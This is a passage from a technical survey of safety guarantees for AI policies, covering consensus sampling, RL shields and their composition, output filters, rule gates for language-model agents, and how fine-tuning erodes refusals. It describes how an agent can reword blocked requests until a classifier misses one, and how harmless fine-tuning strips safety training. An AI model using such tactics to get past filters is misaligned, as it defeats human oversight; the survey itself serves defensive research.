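*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes consensus sampling so that it never abstains. Its method, reliable consensus sampling, keeps a list of rejected outputs. If all R rounds fail, it takes the s listed outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities the models assigned to that output, and it returns the output with the highest total.

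This adds a term to the risk bound:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ.

Here (1 − Z)^R is the probability that all R rounds fail, in which case ordinary consensus sampling would abstain, and ρ is the probability that the output chosen from the list is unsafe. The paper argues that the extra term becomes negligible as R grows. But if the models overlap very little, making it negligible requires an R so large that the first term no longer guarantees anything. The extra term also means that the new bound doesn't preserve hard constraints.

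With the two similar safe models and the hostile one from the table above, the risk rises moderately at R = 5, from 2.1% to 3.8%, and the system always answers. The risk rises much more if the safe models disagree. Suppose the hostile model joins Models 1 and 2 from the A, B, H example, with s = 2 and R = 10. Ordinary consensus sampling abstains 82% of the time and has a risk of about 9%. Reliable consensus sampling returns H about 90% of the time, compared with 34% for an equal mixture. H has the highest acceptance probability because both safe models give it the same 1%. It also has the highest total because the hostile model gives it a probability of 100%, so the system chooses H whenever it is on the list.

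The paper also describes a compromise in which a coin toss after R failures decides whether to abstain or choose from the list. Another addition removes models from later, similar tasks if someone finds that they favoured an unsafe response. It identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy, but it can help only after someone has recognised the harm.

In simulations based on the output probabilities of three Qwen models, 77% of requests to reliable consensus sampling received a response from a safe model, compared with 13% for the original method. Most of the difference arises because the original method abstained on 76% of requests. By subtraction, about 23% of requests to reliable consensus sampling received a response from an unsafe model, nearly twice the original method's rate of about 12%.

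## What does a shield guarantee about the policy it wraps?

A shield can enforce a hard constraint on any policy, even a hostile one. It requires an exact specification of what must not happen, whereas consensus sampling works without a way to identify harmful outputs. Risk thresholds are harder to enforce, because a shield that enforces one on every policy must sometimes interfere with policies that are already safe.

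### From a specification to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, whether the valve is open or not. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The policy controls the valve, with the goal of saving energy.

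The designer first writes the specification as an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state in response to events. For the valve rule, the state records the valve's current setting and how long the valve has been in it. If the valve changes setting too early, the automaton enters an error state and stays there. Another automaton models the environment by specifying how the water level can change in a second under each setting. It includes only which changes are possible, without their probabilities.

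Combining the two automata produces a safety game between the environment and the controller. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the model permits, such as a new water level, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the game ever reaches the error state. The tank's game has 602 states.

An algorithm then finds the winning states, from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with every state except the error state and removes those from which the environment can force the game out of the set. Each removal can make other states meet this condition, so the algorithm repeats the step until nothing changes. For example, it removes the state where the tank holds 98 litres and the valve must stay open for one more second, because the tank could overflow. It then removes the state with 96 litres and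 two seconds to go, because the environment could force the game from there into the state it has just removed.

The finished shield allows an action only if it leads to a winning state. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of maximum inflow would add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank holding less than that.

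### Before or after the policy

A shield placed before the policy works only if the policy can use a list of allowed actions. A shield placed after the policy replaces unsafe actions. It also works with a policy that is already trained, because the policy needs no information about the shield.

The replacement can be any safe action, or the policy's next choice if the policy ranks its options. If the policy outputs probabilities, Heck and colleagues mask the unsafe actions and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If the policy gives no probability to any safe action, their shield picks a safe action at random.

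The guarantee holds after training only if the shield stays in place. A policy that learns behind a corrective shield may keep proposing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them. Anyone who later merges that policy into another model without the shield loses the guarantee.

### The classical guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and interferes as little as possible. Correctness means the system never violates the specification while the environment behaves as the model allows. Every winning state has at least one action that leads to another winning state, so a safe action is always available. Minimum interference means the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, it could lead to a violation that no later action could rule out. Heck and colleagues restate the result for MDPs with known probabilities, where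 the classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged if the permitted risk is zero.

The guarantee therefore covers any composed policy, including a mixture, a product with negative weights or a merged network. In the earlier pillar example, switching at random between two safe policies could cause a collision. A shield would allow either move at the first step, but after a move to the left it would block a move to the right. The risk of collision would fall to zero, and the shield would never interfere with either policy acting alone.

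A shield guarantees only the properties in its specification. If a car's shield brakes to avoid the vehicle in front, and the specification omits the vehicle behind, braking may cause a rear-end collision. The shielded policy may also exceed an expected-cost budget that the base policy met on its own, because the shield changes which states the policy visits. If the shield keeps overriding a badly composed policy's actions, the policy may achieve nothing.

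A shield can be much simpler than the policy it protects. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a simulated car around a block, with a shield that tracked only which sides of the car were close to a wall. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, and it learned faster than an unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

### What the guarantee rests on

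The guarantee requires a conservative model of the environment. In the safety game, the controller wins automatically if the environment does something the model rules out. The shield therefore doesn't have to guard against events the model treats as impossible, but if one happens, its guarantee ends. For example, if a faulty pipe delivered 3 litres a second, a tank at 93 litres could overflow even if the shield worked as designed.

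When no model is available, a shield can be built from a learned one, but the guarantee is weaker. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) build a model from the agent's experience during training and update the shield regularly. The shield blocks actions that have led to violations before, and others that seem similar. It allows other untried actions, since the agent could not explore otherwise. In their experiments, this greatly reduced violations during training, but it can't rule them out.

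The shield also needs correct information about which state the system is in. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library in which the user writes a function that translates observations into states of the model. An error in that function, or a faulty sensor, makes the shield apply the rules for the wrong state. For a set of grid worlds, the library avoids translation errors by generating the model from the environment's definition.

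Finally, each action must have the effects that the model assigns to it. Some of Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds have "sticky" actions, which sometimes repeat. A shield computed without accounting for this could approve one step towards a ledge, and the robot might take two. Changing a policy's weights or probabilities doesn't affect this condition, but some other changes do. If a developer gives a language model a new tool, or makes a robot choose actions half as often, the old shield no longer describes what the actions do, so the developer has to compute a new one.

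### Why a limit on each action is not enough

A hard constraint is often too strict when almost every useful action carries some risk. In one of Heck and colleagues' test environments, a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, the classical shield accepted only 2% of the choices of an agent trained purely for reward.

The usual alternative is a δ-shield, which tolerates a limited risk in each action. It blocks an action if the risk of taking it and then behaving as safely as possible is more than 1/δ times the lowest risk achievable from the same state. Other versions limit the difference between these two risks or, like TempestPy, the action's risk itself.

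Such a shield doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode, because the policy need not act safely after an allowed action. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the system passes through three states. In each of the first two, the policy can take a risky action, with a 10% chance of disaster, or a risk-free one. The third state carries an unavoidable 10% risk. The limit for the episode is 20%. Taking one risky action gives a total risk of 19%, which is within the limit, but taking both raises it to 27.1%. A shield that tests each action against the 20% limit allows both, since each has a risk of 19% if the policy takes no risky action afterwards.

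The gap grows with episode length. If a policy takes a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps, every action passes a 1% test, but the total risk is 63%. Heck and colleagues prove that for any δ and any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which the δ-shield fails to enforce the threshold.

TempestPy's thresholds are therefore limits on single actions. Pranger and Könighofer tested thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in a grid world where the agent can slip into lava. The shielded agents had a few accidents, while an unshielded one kept having them throughout training. The library currently lists every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small environments.

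### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

A shield that uses the history of the whole episode can do better than a δ-shield, but Heck and colleagues prove that even this shield can't match the classical guarantee. Their proof uses the five-state example in which two policies each have a risk of 0.5 and a router that combines them has a risk of 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the episode has reached s₁, and the policy proposes the unsafe action. The shield has no information about what the policy would have done in s₂, so blocking the action could interfere with policy 1, which meets the threshold. Blocking the unsafe action in s₂ could likewise interfere with policy 2. But a shield that allows both actions leaves the router unchanged, and the router always reaches the bad state. A small change to the example extends the result to every threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

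A shield that enforces a risk threshold on every possible combination will, in some environments, alter a base policy that already met the threshold. Anyone who shields a composed policy therefore has to choose between enforcing the threshold on every combination and leaving such base policies unchanged.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues' **optimistic shield** treats the policy as if it would have acted as safely as possible on every branch the episode did not take. At each step, it calculates how much riskier the policy's choice is than the safest one and multiplies this by the probability of reaching that point. Once the running total would exceed the permitted margin, it allows only the safest actions. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can fail to stop an unsafe one. In the five-state example, the unsafe action adds 0.5 to the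 total in either branch, which is just within the limit, so the shield allows it in both branches and the risk is 1.

The **pessimistic shield** assumes the worst about the other branches. It starts from the highest possible risk, tracks how far the policy's choices have reduced it, and permits risky actions only once the worst-case risk is within the threshold. In the three-state example, the worst-case risk is 27.1% and the threshold is 20%. If the policy takes the risk-free action first, the worst-case risk falls to 19%, so the shield allows the risky action next. If the policy proposes tossing a fair coin in the first state, the worst-case risk falls only to about 23%, so the shield overrides it. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe but often leaves permitted risk unused. In the five-state example, it blocks both unsafe actions and brings the risk to zero, although the threshold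 allows 0.5.

A **saturated shield** is safe and can't allow any additional policy without becoming unsafe. In the five-state example, such a shield can permit the unsafe action with probability up to p in s₁ and up to 1 − p in s₂, so the total risk is at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Setting p = 1 leaves policy 1 unchanged and overrules policy 2, and setting p = 0 does the reverse, so the designer has to decide which policies to favour.

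Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for finding one. Instead, they build a shield from a log of an agent's choices. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and add the logged choices one by one, keeping each only if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow still meets the threshold. As the log grows, the shield approaches a saturated one. Another version starts without a log and updates the shield after each episode.

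The experiments tested the shields in four simulated environments with three kinds of agent and three thresholds. The table gives the results for reward-seeking agents in two of the environments, a power-management task with a 5% limit and the larger of two drone-delivery tasks with a 20% limit. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Shield | Power: risk | Power: allowed | Drone: risk | Drone: allowed |
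|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 77% | 0% | 16% |
| δ-shield (limit on the difference) | 47.9% | about 100% | 13.9% | 92% |
| Optimistic | 16.1% | about 100% | 58.6% | 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 77% | 0% | 16% |
| Built from a log | 5.0% | 85% | 20.0% | 74% |
| Built during use | 4.7% | 84% | 19.7% | 73% |

The shields built from experience used nearly all the permitted risk without exceeding it. In the drone task, the δ-shield also stayed within the limit and allowed more of the agent's choices, but the power-management result shows that this was luck. The pessimistic shield was no more useful than the classical one. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions a second, so speed was not a serious obstacle.

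A shield built from one policy's log guarantees safety for every other policy too. However, the risks it permits are those the old policy tended to choose. If a developer replaces that policy with a composed one, the shield may block many acceptable choices until it has new data.

### Shields from uncertain models

The shields for risk thresholds described so far require the environment's exact probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities from samples instead. They try each action in each state many times and calculate an interval for the probability of every outcome. In their experiments, they make the intervals wide enough to be 95% confident that all of them contain the true probabilities. The shield then has to meet the risk threshold even under the worst probabilities within those intervals.

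The shield keeps a violation budget that starts at the permitted risk. At each step, the policy chooses an action and assigns a new budget to every state that might come next. Each state's budget must be at least an upper estimate of the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the average of the new budgets can't exceed the current budget, even under the worst-case probabilities of reaching those states. The total risk therefore never exceeds the initial budget.

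Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield admits is safe and that, under some conditions, the shield does not reduce a safe policy's reward. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because their shield gets more information. Heck and colleagues' shields receive only the history and the policy's next choice, whereas this shield also needs the policy to specify in advance where it will use its risk. In the five-state example, policy 1 would assign a budget of 1 to s₁ and 0 to s₂, and the shield would then enforce that allocation. An ordinary trained policy does not provide an allocation, so a developer who puts this shield around a composed policy needs an extra component to divide the budget. If that component divides it badly, the shield will block safe behaviour.

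The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pac-Man game, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the required safety level when samples were scarce. The robust shields met it but earned less reward until they had more data, and with very few samples it was sometimes impossible to construct one. The safety measurements come from only 15 episodes in each of three runs, so even a perfect score would be consistent with a violation rate of about 6%. The proof is stronger evidence, but it requires the designer to know which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for each, because sampling can't show that an outcome never happens.

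### Filters that make mistakes

Language model developers usually have no exact test for a harmful answer. They can train a classifier to check each output and have the model try again when the classifier flags one. This resembles a shield placed after the policy, but how much safety it provides depends on the policy underneath.

Suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful outputs and wrongly rejects 1% of harmless ones. If the model's own risk is r, the risk after filtering and resampling is

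0.05r / (0.05r + 0.99(1 − r)).

When r is 1%, the filtered risk is about 0.05%. If composition raises r to 50%, the risk with the same filter rises to 4.8%, nearly a hundred times as much. For the earlier combination of two experts with a reference model, which produced H 72% of the time, the filtered risk would be 11.5%. If a model produced only harmful outputs, one would eventually pass the filter. Returning no answer after the first alarm is safer. With r at 50%, this would reduce the risk to 2.5%, but the system would refuse to answer 48% of the time.

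These figures hold only if the error rates stay the same, but composition can also change the kind of harmful output and make it harder to recognise. Developers who measured the miss rate on the base policy's outputs therefore need to measure it again on the composed policy's outputs.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a further problem with filtering the actions of agents, which are language models that use tools to act in the world. An agent may respond to a blocked action by proposing a different one, so tests on a fixed set of actions don't show how well the filter will work in use. If an agent keeps rewording a forbidden request and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each version, the agent has about a 50% chance of getting one through within 14 attempts.

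### Exact rules for language-model agents

Some rules for agents can be enforced without a classifier. Ray considers an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules. It must not send personal information to anyone outside an approved list, transfer more than a fixed amount per day to any recipient, or send anything after the user withdraws permission. A program can check the last two rules exactly from a record of past actions. The first needs a classifier, which can make mistakes, and Ray shows that no wrapper using the same information as the classifier can achieve a better trade-off between misses and false alarms than the best one that information allows.

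Ray proves a counterpart of the classical theorem for the exact rules. A gate that checks each action before it takes effect can prevent every violation without blocking any compliant behaviour, provided it can recognise a violation as soon as one would occur. The gate needs no model of the environment, because blocking an email or a payment never breaks rules of this kind. By contrast, doing nothing is not safe for a car heading for a cliff. The gate can't enforce a rule such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", since it would have to approve the payment before knowing whether the confirmation would come.

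*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a working system of this type, AGENT-C. Developers write rules about the order of an agent's actions, and the system translates them into logical formulas and restricts the model's output so that the agent can't break them. In tests on several benchmarks, the agents followed the rules 100% of the time, caused no harm, and completed at least as many tasks as agents with other safeguards. An exact check should produce perfect compliance whatever model it wraps. The absence of harm is a weaker result, because it depends on the rules covering every harm that could arise. The paper also uses language models to write the rules from ordinary policy documents, and if a model leaves out or misstates a rule, the system will enforce the wrong specification.

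## Do shields stay sound when they are combined or updated?

A robot may need one shield against collisions and another against running out of power, and its developers may update either shield while the robot is in use. If the robot takes only actions that every shield allows, each shield's guarantee still holds. The guarantees can fail if the robot may take an action that only one shield allows, or if a shield changes in the middle of an episode. The shields can also leave the robot with no permitted action, unless the designer plans for all the requirements together.

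### What both shields allow, and what either allows

Heck and colleagues define two ways to combine shields that guard against the same bad event. The meet leaves a policy's choice unchanged only if both shields would, while the join does so if at least one would. Both replace a rejected choice with the safest available actions. Every shield in this framework accepts those actions, so the meet always allows at least one choice.

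The shields form a lattice under these operations. One shield ranks above another if it allows every policy the other allows and more. The lowest shield allows only the safest actions, and the highest allows everything. The meet of two shields is the most permissive shield that ranks no higher than either, and the join is the least permissive shield that ranks no lower than either.

These definitions imply that the meet preserves a risk threshold. A policy running behind the meet makes only choices that both shields allow, so applying either shield alone to the resulting behaviour would not change it. If one of the shields is safe, that behaviour must be safe too. A developer can therefore combine a shield that enforces a 1% limit with an untested one of the same form and still be sure of the 1% limit.

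The join of two shields can exceed the risk limit that each shield meets. In the five-state example from the previous section, one shield might allow the unsafe action only in s₁ and another only in s₂. Each limits the risk to 0.5, but their join allows both actions and the risk rises to 1. As with history mixing, the risk can't exceed the sum of the two limits. Two shields with limits of 0.5% therefore have a join that meets a limit of 1%, and a hard constraint (a limit of 0) still holds.

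To keep the original threshold, a developer has to check each join, as Heck and colleagues do whenever they add a logged choice to a shield. They calculate the highest risk the join would allow by working backwards from the ends of the logged histories, after which they assume the policy will act as safely as possible. At each earlier point, they take the riskiest choice the join permits. The join is safe if and only if the resulting risk at the start is within the threshold.

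The order of these additions affects the final shield. In the five-state example, adding the unsafe action in s₁ uses up all the permitted risk, so the check then rejects the unsafe action in s₂. An action of little value can therefore exclude a better one if it is added first.

Heck and colleagues also prove that joining all the saturated shields, each of them safe, produces the unsafe optimistic shield.

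### Updating a shield during an episode

A shield that learns from use can become unsafe if it updates too soon. Suppose the shield in the five-state example starts by allowing only the safest actions and runs the check whenever the policy proposes something new. The episode reaches s₁ and the policy proposes the unsafe action. A shield that allows this action only in s₁ has a risk of 0.5, so the update passes the check and the policy takes the action. If the episode had reached s₂ instead, the same check would have approved the unsafe action there. The policy therefore reaches the bad state every time, even though every shield meets the threshold. The branch is random and determines which update the shield makes, so over many episodes the system behaves like the unsafe join.

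Updating the shield between episodes avoids this, because the same shield then covers both branches. Each episode runs under a single safe shield, whatever the system learned from earlier ones. However, the shield blocks a new choice the first time the policy proposes it and cannot allow it until the next episode.

An update can still be unsafe when it is scheduled for a fixed time. If the risky decision comes at the first step in one branch and at the second step in the other, replacing one safe shield with another between the two steps can permit the risky decision in both branches. However, a developer can safely tighten a shield during an episode by replacing it with its meet with another shield, because the original shield would have allowed every choice in the episode. For a hard constraint, even a completely new shield is acceptable if it can guarantee safety from the current state.

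### Shields for different requirements

Two shields that guard against different events may have no allowed action in common. In the following grid, a robot travels from the top left to the bottom right and must move one cell right or down at each step. One shield keeps it out of the wet cell, and another keeps it out of the cell where people are working.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
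| Row 1 | start | X | wet |
| Row 2 | clear | people | clear |
| Row 3 | clear | clear | goal |

At the start, the first shield allows the robot to move right to X, because it can then go down and stay dry. The second shield also allows this move, because the robot can then continue right and avoid the people. A system that intersects the two lists of allowed actions would let the robot move to X. Once there, the first shield allows only a move down and the second allows only a move right, so no action is allowed by both. Each shield was correct about its own requirement, but each allowed the move to X because of a next move that the other forbids.

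Solving one safety game for both requirements fixes this. The algorithm treats the wet cell and the people's cell as errors and removes them. It then removes X, since both moves from X lead to removed cells. The only move left at the start is down, and the robot reaches the goal along the left and bottom edges. X is winning in each of the separate games, but with different strategies, and a state is winning in the joint game only if a single strategy satisfies both requirements from there.

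In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016), Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues study the same problem in programs that can neither stop nor delay their output, such as a pacemaker's controller. Their enforcer edits inputs and outputs that would break a safety rule. They prove that an enforcer exists exactly when every acceptable state of the rule's automaton has at least one event that leads to another acceptable state. If a rule doesn't meet this condition, they remove its dead ends repeatedly, much as the safety-game algorithm does. This repairs some rules, but for others it removes the starting state, which means no enforcer exists. This would happen in the grid if the cell below the start were also forbidden.

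### When barrier functions conflict

Robots that move continuously face a similar problem. Engineers often describe their safe states with a control barrier function, a quantity h, such as the distance to a wall, that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller may let h fall at a rate of at most α × h, where α is a positive constant. This limit shrinks to zero at the edge, so h never becomes negative.

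With several barriers, the controller needs an action that satisfies all the limits at once. If one exists in every state where no barrier is negative, and the controller always chooses such an action in a way that varies smoothly with the state, the robot meets every requirement. For many robots, each limit is a linear inequality aᵢ · u ≥ bᵢ, where u is the list of motor commands and aᵢ and bᵢ depend on the current state. These inequalities have no common solution exactly when there are nonnegative weights λᵢ for which

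Σ λᵢaᵢ = 0 and Σ λᵢbᵢ > 0.

Adding the weighted inequalities would then imply that zero is at least as large as a positive number. If the vectors aᵢ are linearly independent, no such weights exist, so the barriers can't conflict. But limits on the motors add more inequalities, which can create a conflict.

Suppose a robot in a narrow corridor is d metres from a wall ahead, and a cart b metres behind it is moving toward the wall at 1 metre per second. With α equal to 1 per second, the barrier for the wall limits the robot's forward speed to at most d, and the barrier for the cart requires a speed of at least 1 − b. The robot can satisfy both only while b + d is at least 1. This sum is the cart's distance from the wall, so it falls by 1 metre every second. If it starts at 4 metres, the barriers conflict after three seconds.

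The robot could satisfy either barrier alone forever, by stopping for the wall or matching the cart's speed. If the corridor had a side door, the robot could leave in time, but neither barrier requires it to. To fix this, as in the grid, the designer has to find a smaller set of states in which the robot always has an action that satisfies every limit and keeps it inside the set.

### Shields for several agents

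Joint games quickly become too large to solve because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) avoids a joint game by giving each agent its own shield, which can rely on guarantees from other agents' shields.

Their first example is a line of ten cars, numbered from back to front. Every car except the front one has a shield, which receives that car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. A crash stops both cars and leaves them uncontrollable. No shield can be built for car 2 in isolation, because car 1 could hit car 2 from behind, leaving it unable to control the gap ahead. The shield can be built on the assumption that car 1 will never hit car 2, which car 1's shield guarantees.

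The general rule gives each agent i a safety property φᵢ, chosen so that the properties together imply the requirement for the whole system. The designer then has to show, for every agent, that

if φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁ hold, then shield i guarantees φᵢ.

If this is true for every agent and the shields always allow at least one joint action, the whole system is safe. The proof takes the agents in order. Agent 1 has no assumption, so φ₁ holds. This makes agent 2's assumption true, so φ₂ holds, and so on. Unlike the two shields in the grid, the cars' shields can't require incompatible actions from the same car, because each shield restricts only its own car's acceleration.

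The numbering also rules out circular assumptions. Suppose two robots are next to the same empty cell, and each is guaranteed to stay out as long as the other does. If both enter at once, they collide, but neither guarantee is violated because each applied only if the other robot stayed out. The rule of Brorholt and colleagues would require one robot to stay out unconditionally before the other's guarantee could depend on it.

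An agent's shield also has to account for what the agent can't observe. In a small example, two agents each control a switch that only they can see, and the only unsafe state is both switches being on. If each shield allows "on" because the other switch might be off, both agents can turn their switches on. The method therefore treats a local state as safe only if it is safe for every value of the variables the agent can't see. If this rule is applied equally to both agents, neither can ever turn its switch on. The designer can do better by requiring one agent to keep its switch off and leaving the other free.

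Computing separate shields was much faster than computing a single shield for all the cars. The researchers stopped computing a single shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, the single shield took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for separate ones. At the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and the researchers reused it for every controlled car in the line of ten. In a second example, a chemical plant with ten production units, computing the shields took less than a second.

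The shielded cars had no safety violations in the evaluation, as the theorem predicts. They kept larger gaps than the best policy trained without a shield, which drove very close to the car ahead, at some risk of a crash. As with a single shield, a developer can replace any car's policy without recomputing anything. The same is not true of removing a shield, because the shields of cars further forward may depend on it.

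Brorholt and colleagues choose the properties φᵢ by hand and have no algorithm for finding them. In the plant, the original requirement was that no unit overflows and that the two units supplying consumers never run dry. One of those two can't guarantee by itself that it won't run dry, because its outside supplier may deliver less than the consumer takes. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required that no unit ever run dry, so that each could rely on the units that supply it. This makes the proof possible but forbids some behaviour that the original requirement allowed.

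### When the robot is unsure where it is

A shield is harder still to compute if the robot doesn't know exactly which state it is in. The shield must then consider every set of states that might fit the robot's observations, and n states can form up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a shield for each. If the robot could be in either of two quadrants, it may take only actions that both shields allow.

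They prove that no sequence of allowed actions can reach a forbidden state, but the theorem does not guarantee that an allowed action will always exist. The model of each part includes the cells just across its border, but treats them as end points where nothing more happens. If a cell across the border is harmless in itself but leads only to forbidden cells, like X in the grid, the shield can let the robot enter it. The shield for the next part would then have no safe action to allow.

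Dividing the environment usually made shields faster to compute. The time fell from 598 seconds to 55 for a 10-by-10 maze with traps, and from 1,510 seconds to 213 for one pursuit task. For a 20-by-20 maze, the divided version took 27 minutes, while the single shield was still unfinished after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. In the smallest maze, dividing was slower, taking two seconds instead of one.

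Carr and colleagues recorded no safety violations during or after training, with either the divided shields or a single shield. During training, 75% of runs with the divided shields succeeded, compared with 90% with a single shield. After training, 95% of runs succeeded with either kind.

### Enforcers in series

Developers can also place shields or other enforcers in series, so that each one receives the previous one's output. For the shields of Heck and colleagues, the order makes no difference as long as both shields receive the history of what the system actually did. The result is the meet of the two shields, because a choice passes unchanged only if both accept it, and if one substitutes the safest actions, the other accepts those too.

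Order can matter when enforcers make other kinds of correction. Suppose a heater may run only with a fan on, and the fan and a pump must not run together. One enforcer turns the fan on if the heater would run without it, and another turns the pump off if it would run with the fan. A program proposes turning on the heater and the pump but not the fan. If the heater enforcer acts first, it turns the fan on, and the pump enforcer then turns the pump off, which satisfies both rules. If the pump enforcer acts first, it changes nothing because the fan is off, and the heater enforcer then breaks the second rule by turning the fan on while the pump is running.

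If the second enforcer turned off the fan instead of the pump, neither order would work, because each correction would undo the other. The last enforcer always secures its own rule, but an earlier rule holds only if later corrections don't break it. An enforcer that stores only its own output will also have a false record of what happened if a later component changes an action.

Other enforcers hold events back without changing them. *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (2022) studies enforcers that release the longest opening part of a sequence that satisfies their rule. It shows that placing them in series does not always satisfy both rules. For example, one enforcer might release emails only in pairs and another only in threes. If four emails arrive, the first releases all four and the second passes on three, which breaks the rule about pairs. If the order is reversed and three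 emails arrive, the system sends two, which breaks the rule about threes.

Series composition does work if the rule enforced first is a safety property, meaning that a sequence that breaks it can't be repaired by later actions. Suppose an agent may take at most three actions a day and must follow every payment with a confirmation. It proposes two payments, each followed by a confirmation. If the enforcer for the daily limit comes first, it passes on the first three actions, and the confirmation enforcer then holds back the second payment because its confirmation is missing. In the reverse order, the confirmation enforcer releases all four actions and the daily limit cuts off the last one, so the second payment goes out without its confirmation.

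For rules that are not safety properties, *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* proves that a parallel arrangement works. Both enforcers receive the original sequence, and the system releases it only when both would release all of it. The emails would then go out in groups of six. This arrangement suits emails, which can wait, but not a pacemaker, whose enforcer must produce an output at every step.

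## How much safety does further fine-tuning remove?

Unlike a shield, fine-tuning changes the policy itself, so the bounds for mixtures and products don't apply and developers have to measure the effect. In published tests, further fine-tuning removed anywhere from almost none to almost all of a model's refusals, and training on harmless data was sometimes enough to remove them.

Once training has finished, the new model's weights are the sum of two parts, the safety-trained model's weights θ and an update Δθ. Training looks for the Δθ that minimises

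Σ −log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ), summed over the training examples,

where uᵢ is a prompt and aᵢ is the response the developer wants. Unless the examples include refusals, nothing in this sum rewards the model for keeping them. With an adapter, Δθ is the low-rank product BA. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change.

### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote fine-tuning in this form in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* and measured its effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of responses that received the most harmful grade before and after fine-tuning.

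| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety less than fine-tuning on harmful data, but people who use harmless data have no reason to expect any loss. After harmless fine-tuning, the models were consistently more vulnerable to requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than to other kinds, so an average refusal rate can hide a larger loss in one category.

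### Newer models and other media

Newer models can lose even more safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless Alpaca examples. They also tested two versions with extra safety training, which gave no harmful responses to the test prompts before fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses.

| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, adapter | 5,000 examples, adapter |
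|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

A perfect score before fine-tuning did not predict a good score afterwards. The version with 256 extra safety examples scored worse than the released model after every kind of fine-tuning in the table.

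Full fine-tuning also damaged general knowledge. The released model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 69% to 55% after training on 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer would probably reject a model for that score alone. The adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying because it left the MMLU score at 65%, so a developer who tested only general ability could easily miss that nearly half the responses to harmful prompts were now harmful. The increase in harmful responses varied between models. With the released version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an adapter trained on 5,000 examples raised the rate only from 7% to 9%.

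Models that take speech as input show similar losses. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained adapters for three such models on harmless spoken questions and answers, then played each model the harmful requests from AdvBench in a synthetic voice. They compared randomly chosen training data with recordings that were unusually similar or dissimilar to harmful requests, in wording or sound. The ranges below cover training sets of different sizes.

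| Model | Before | Random data | Similar data, worst result | Dissimilar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 3–33% | 87% | 0.2–22% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 14–25% | 32% | 1–6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5–12% | 38% | 2–11% |

Fine-tuning on dissimilar data made Audio Flamingo 3 safer, but still made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe. Fine-tuning Audio Flamingo 3 on one set of recordings raised its rate of harmful responses to 20%, while fine-tuning it on transcripts of the same recordings lowered the rate to 2%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the transcripts reduced safety more than the recordings did.

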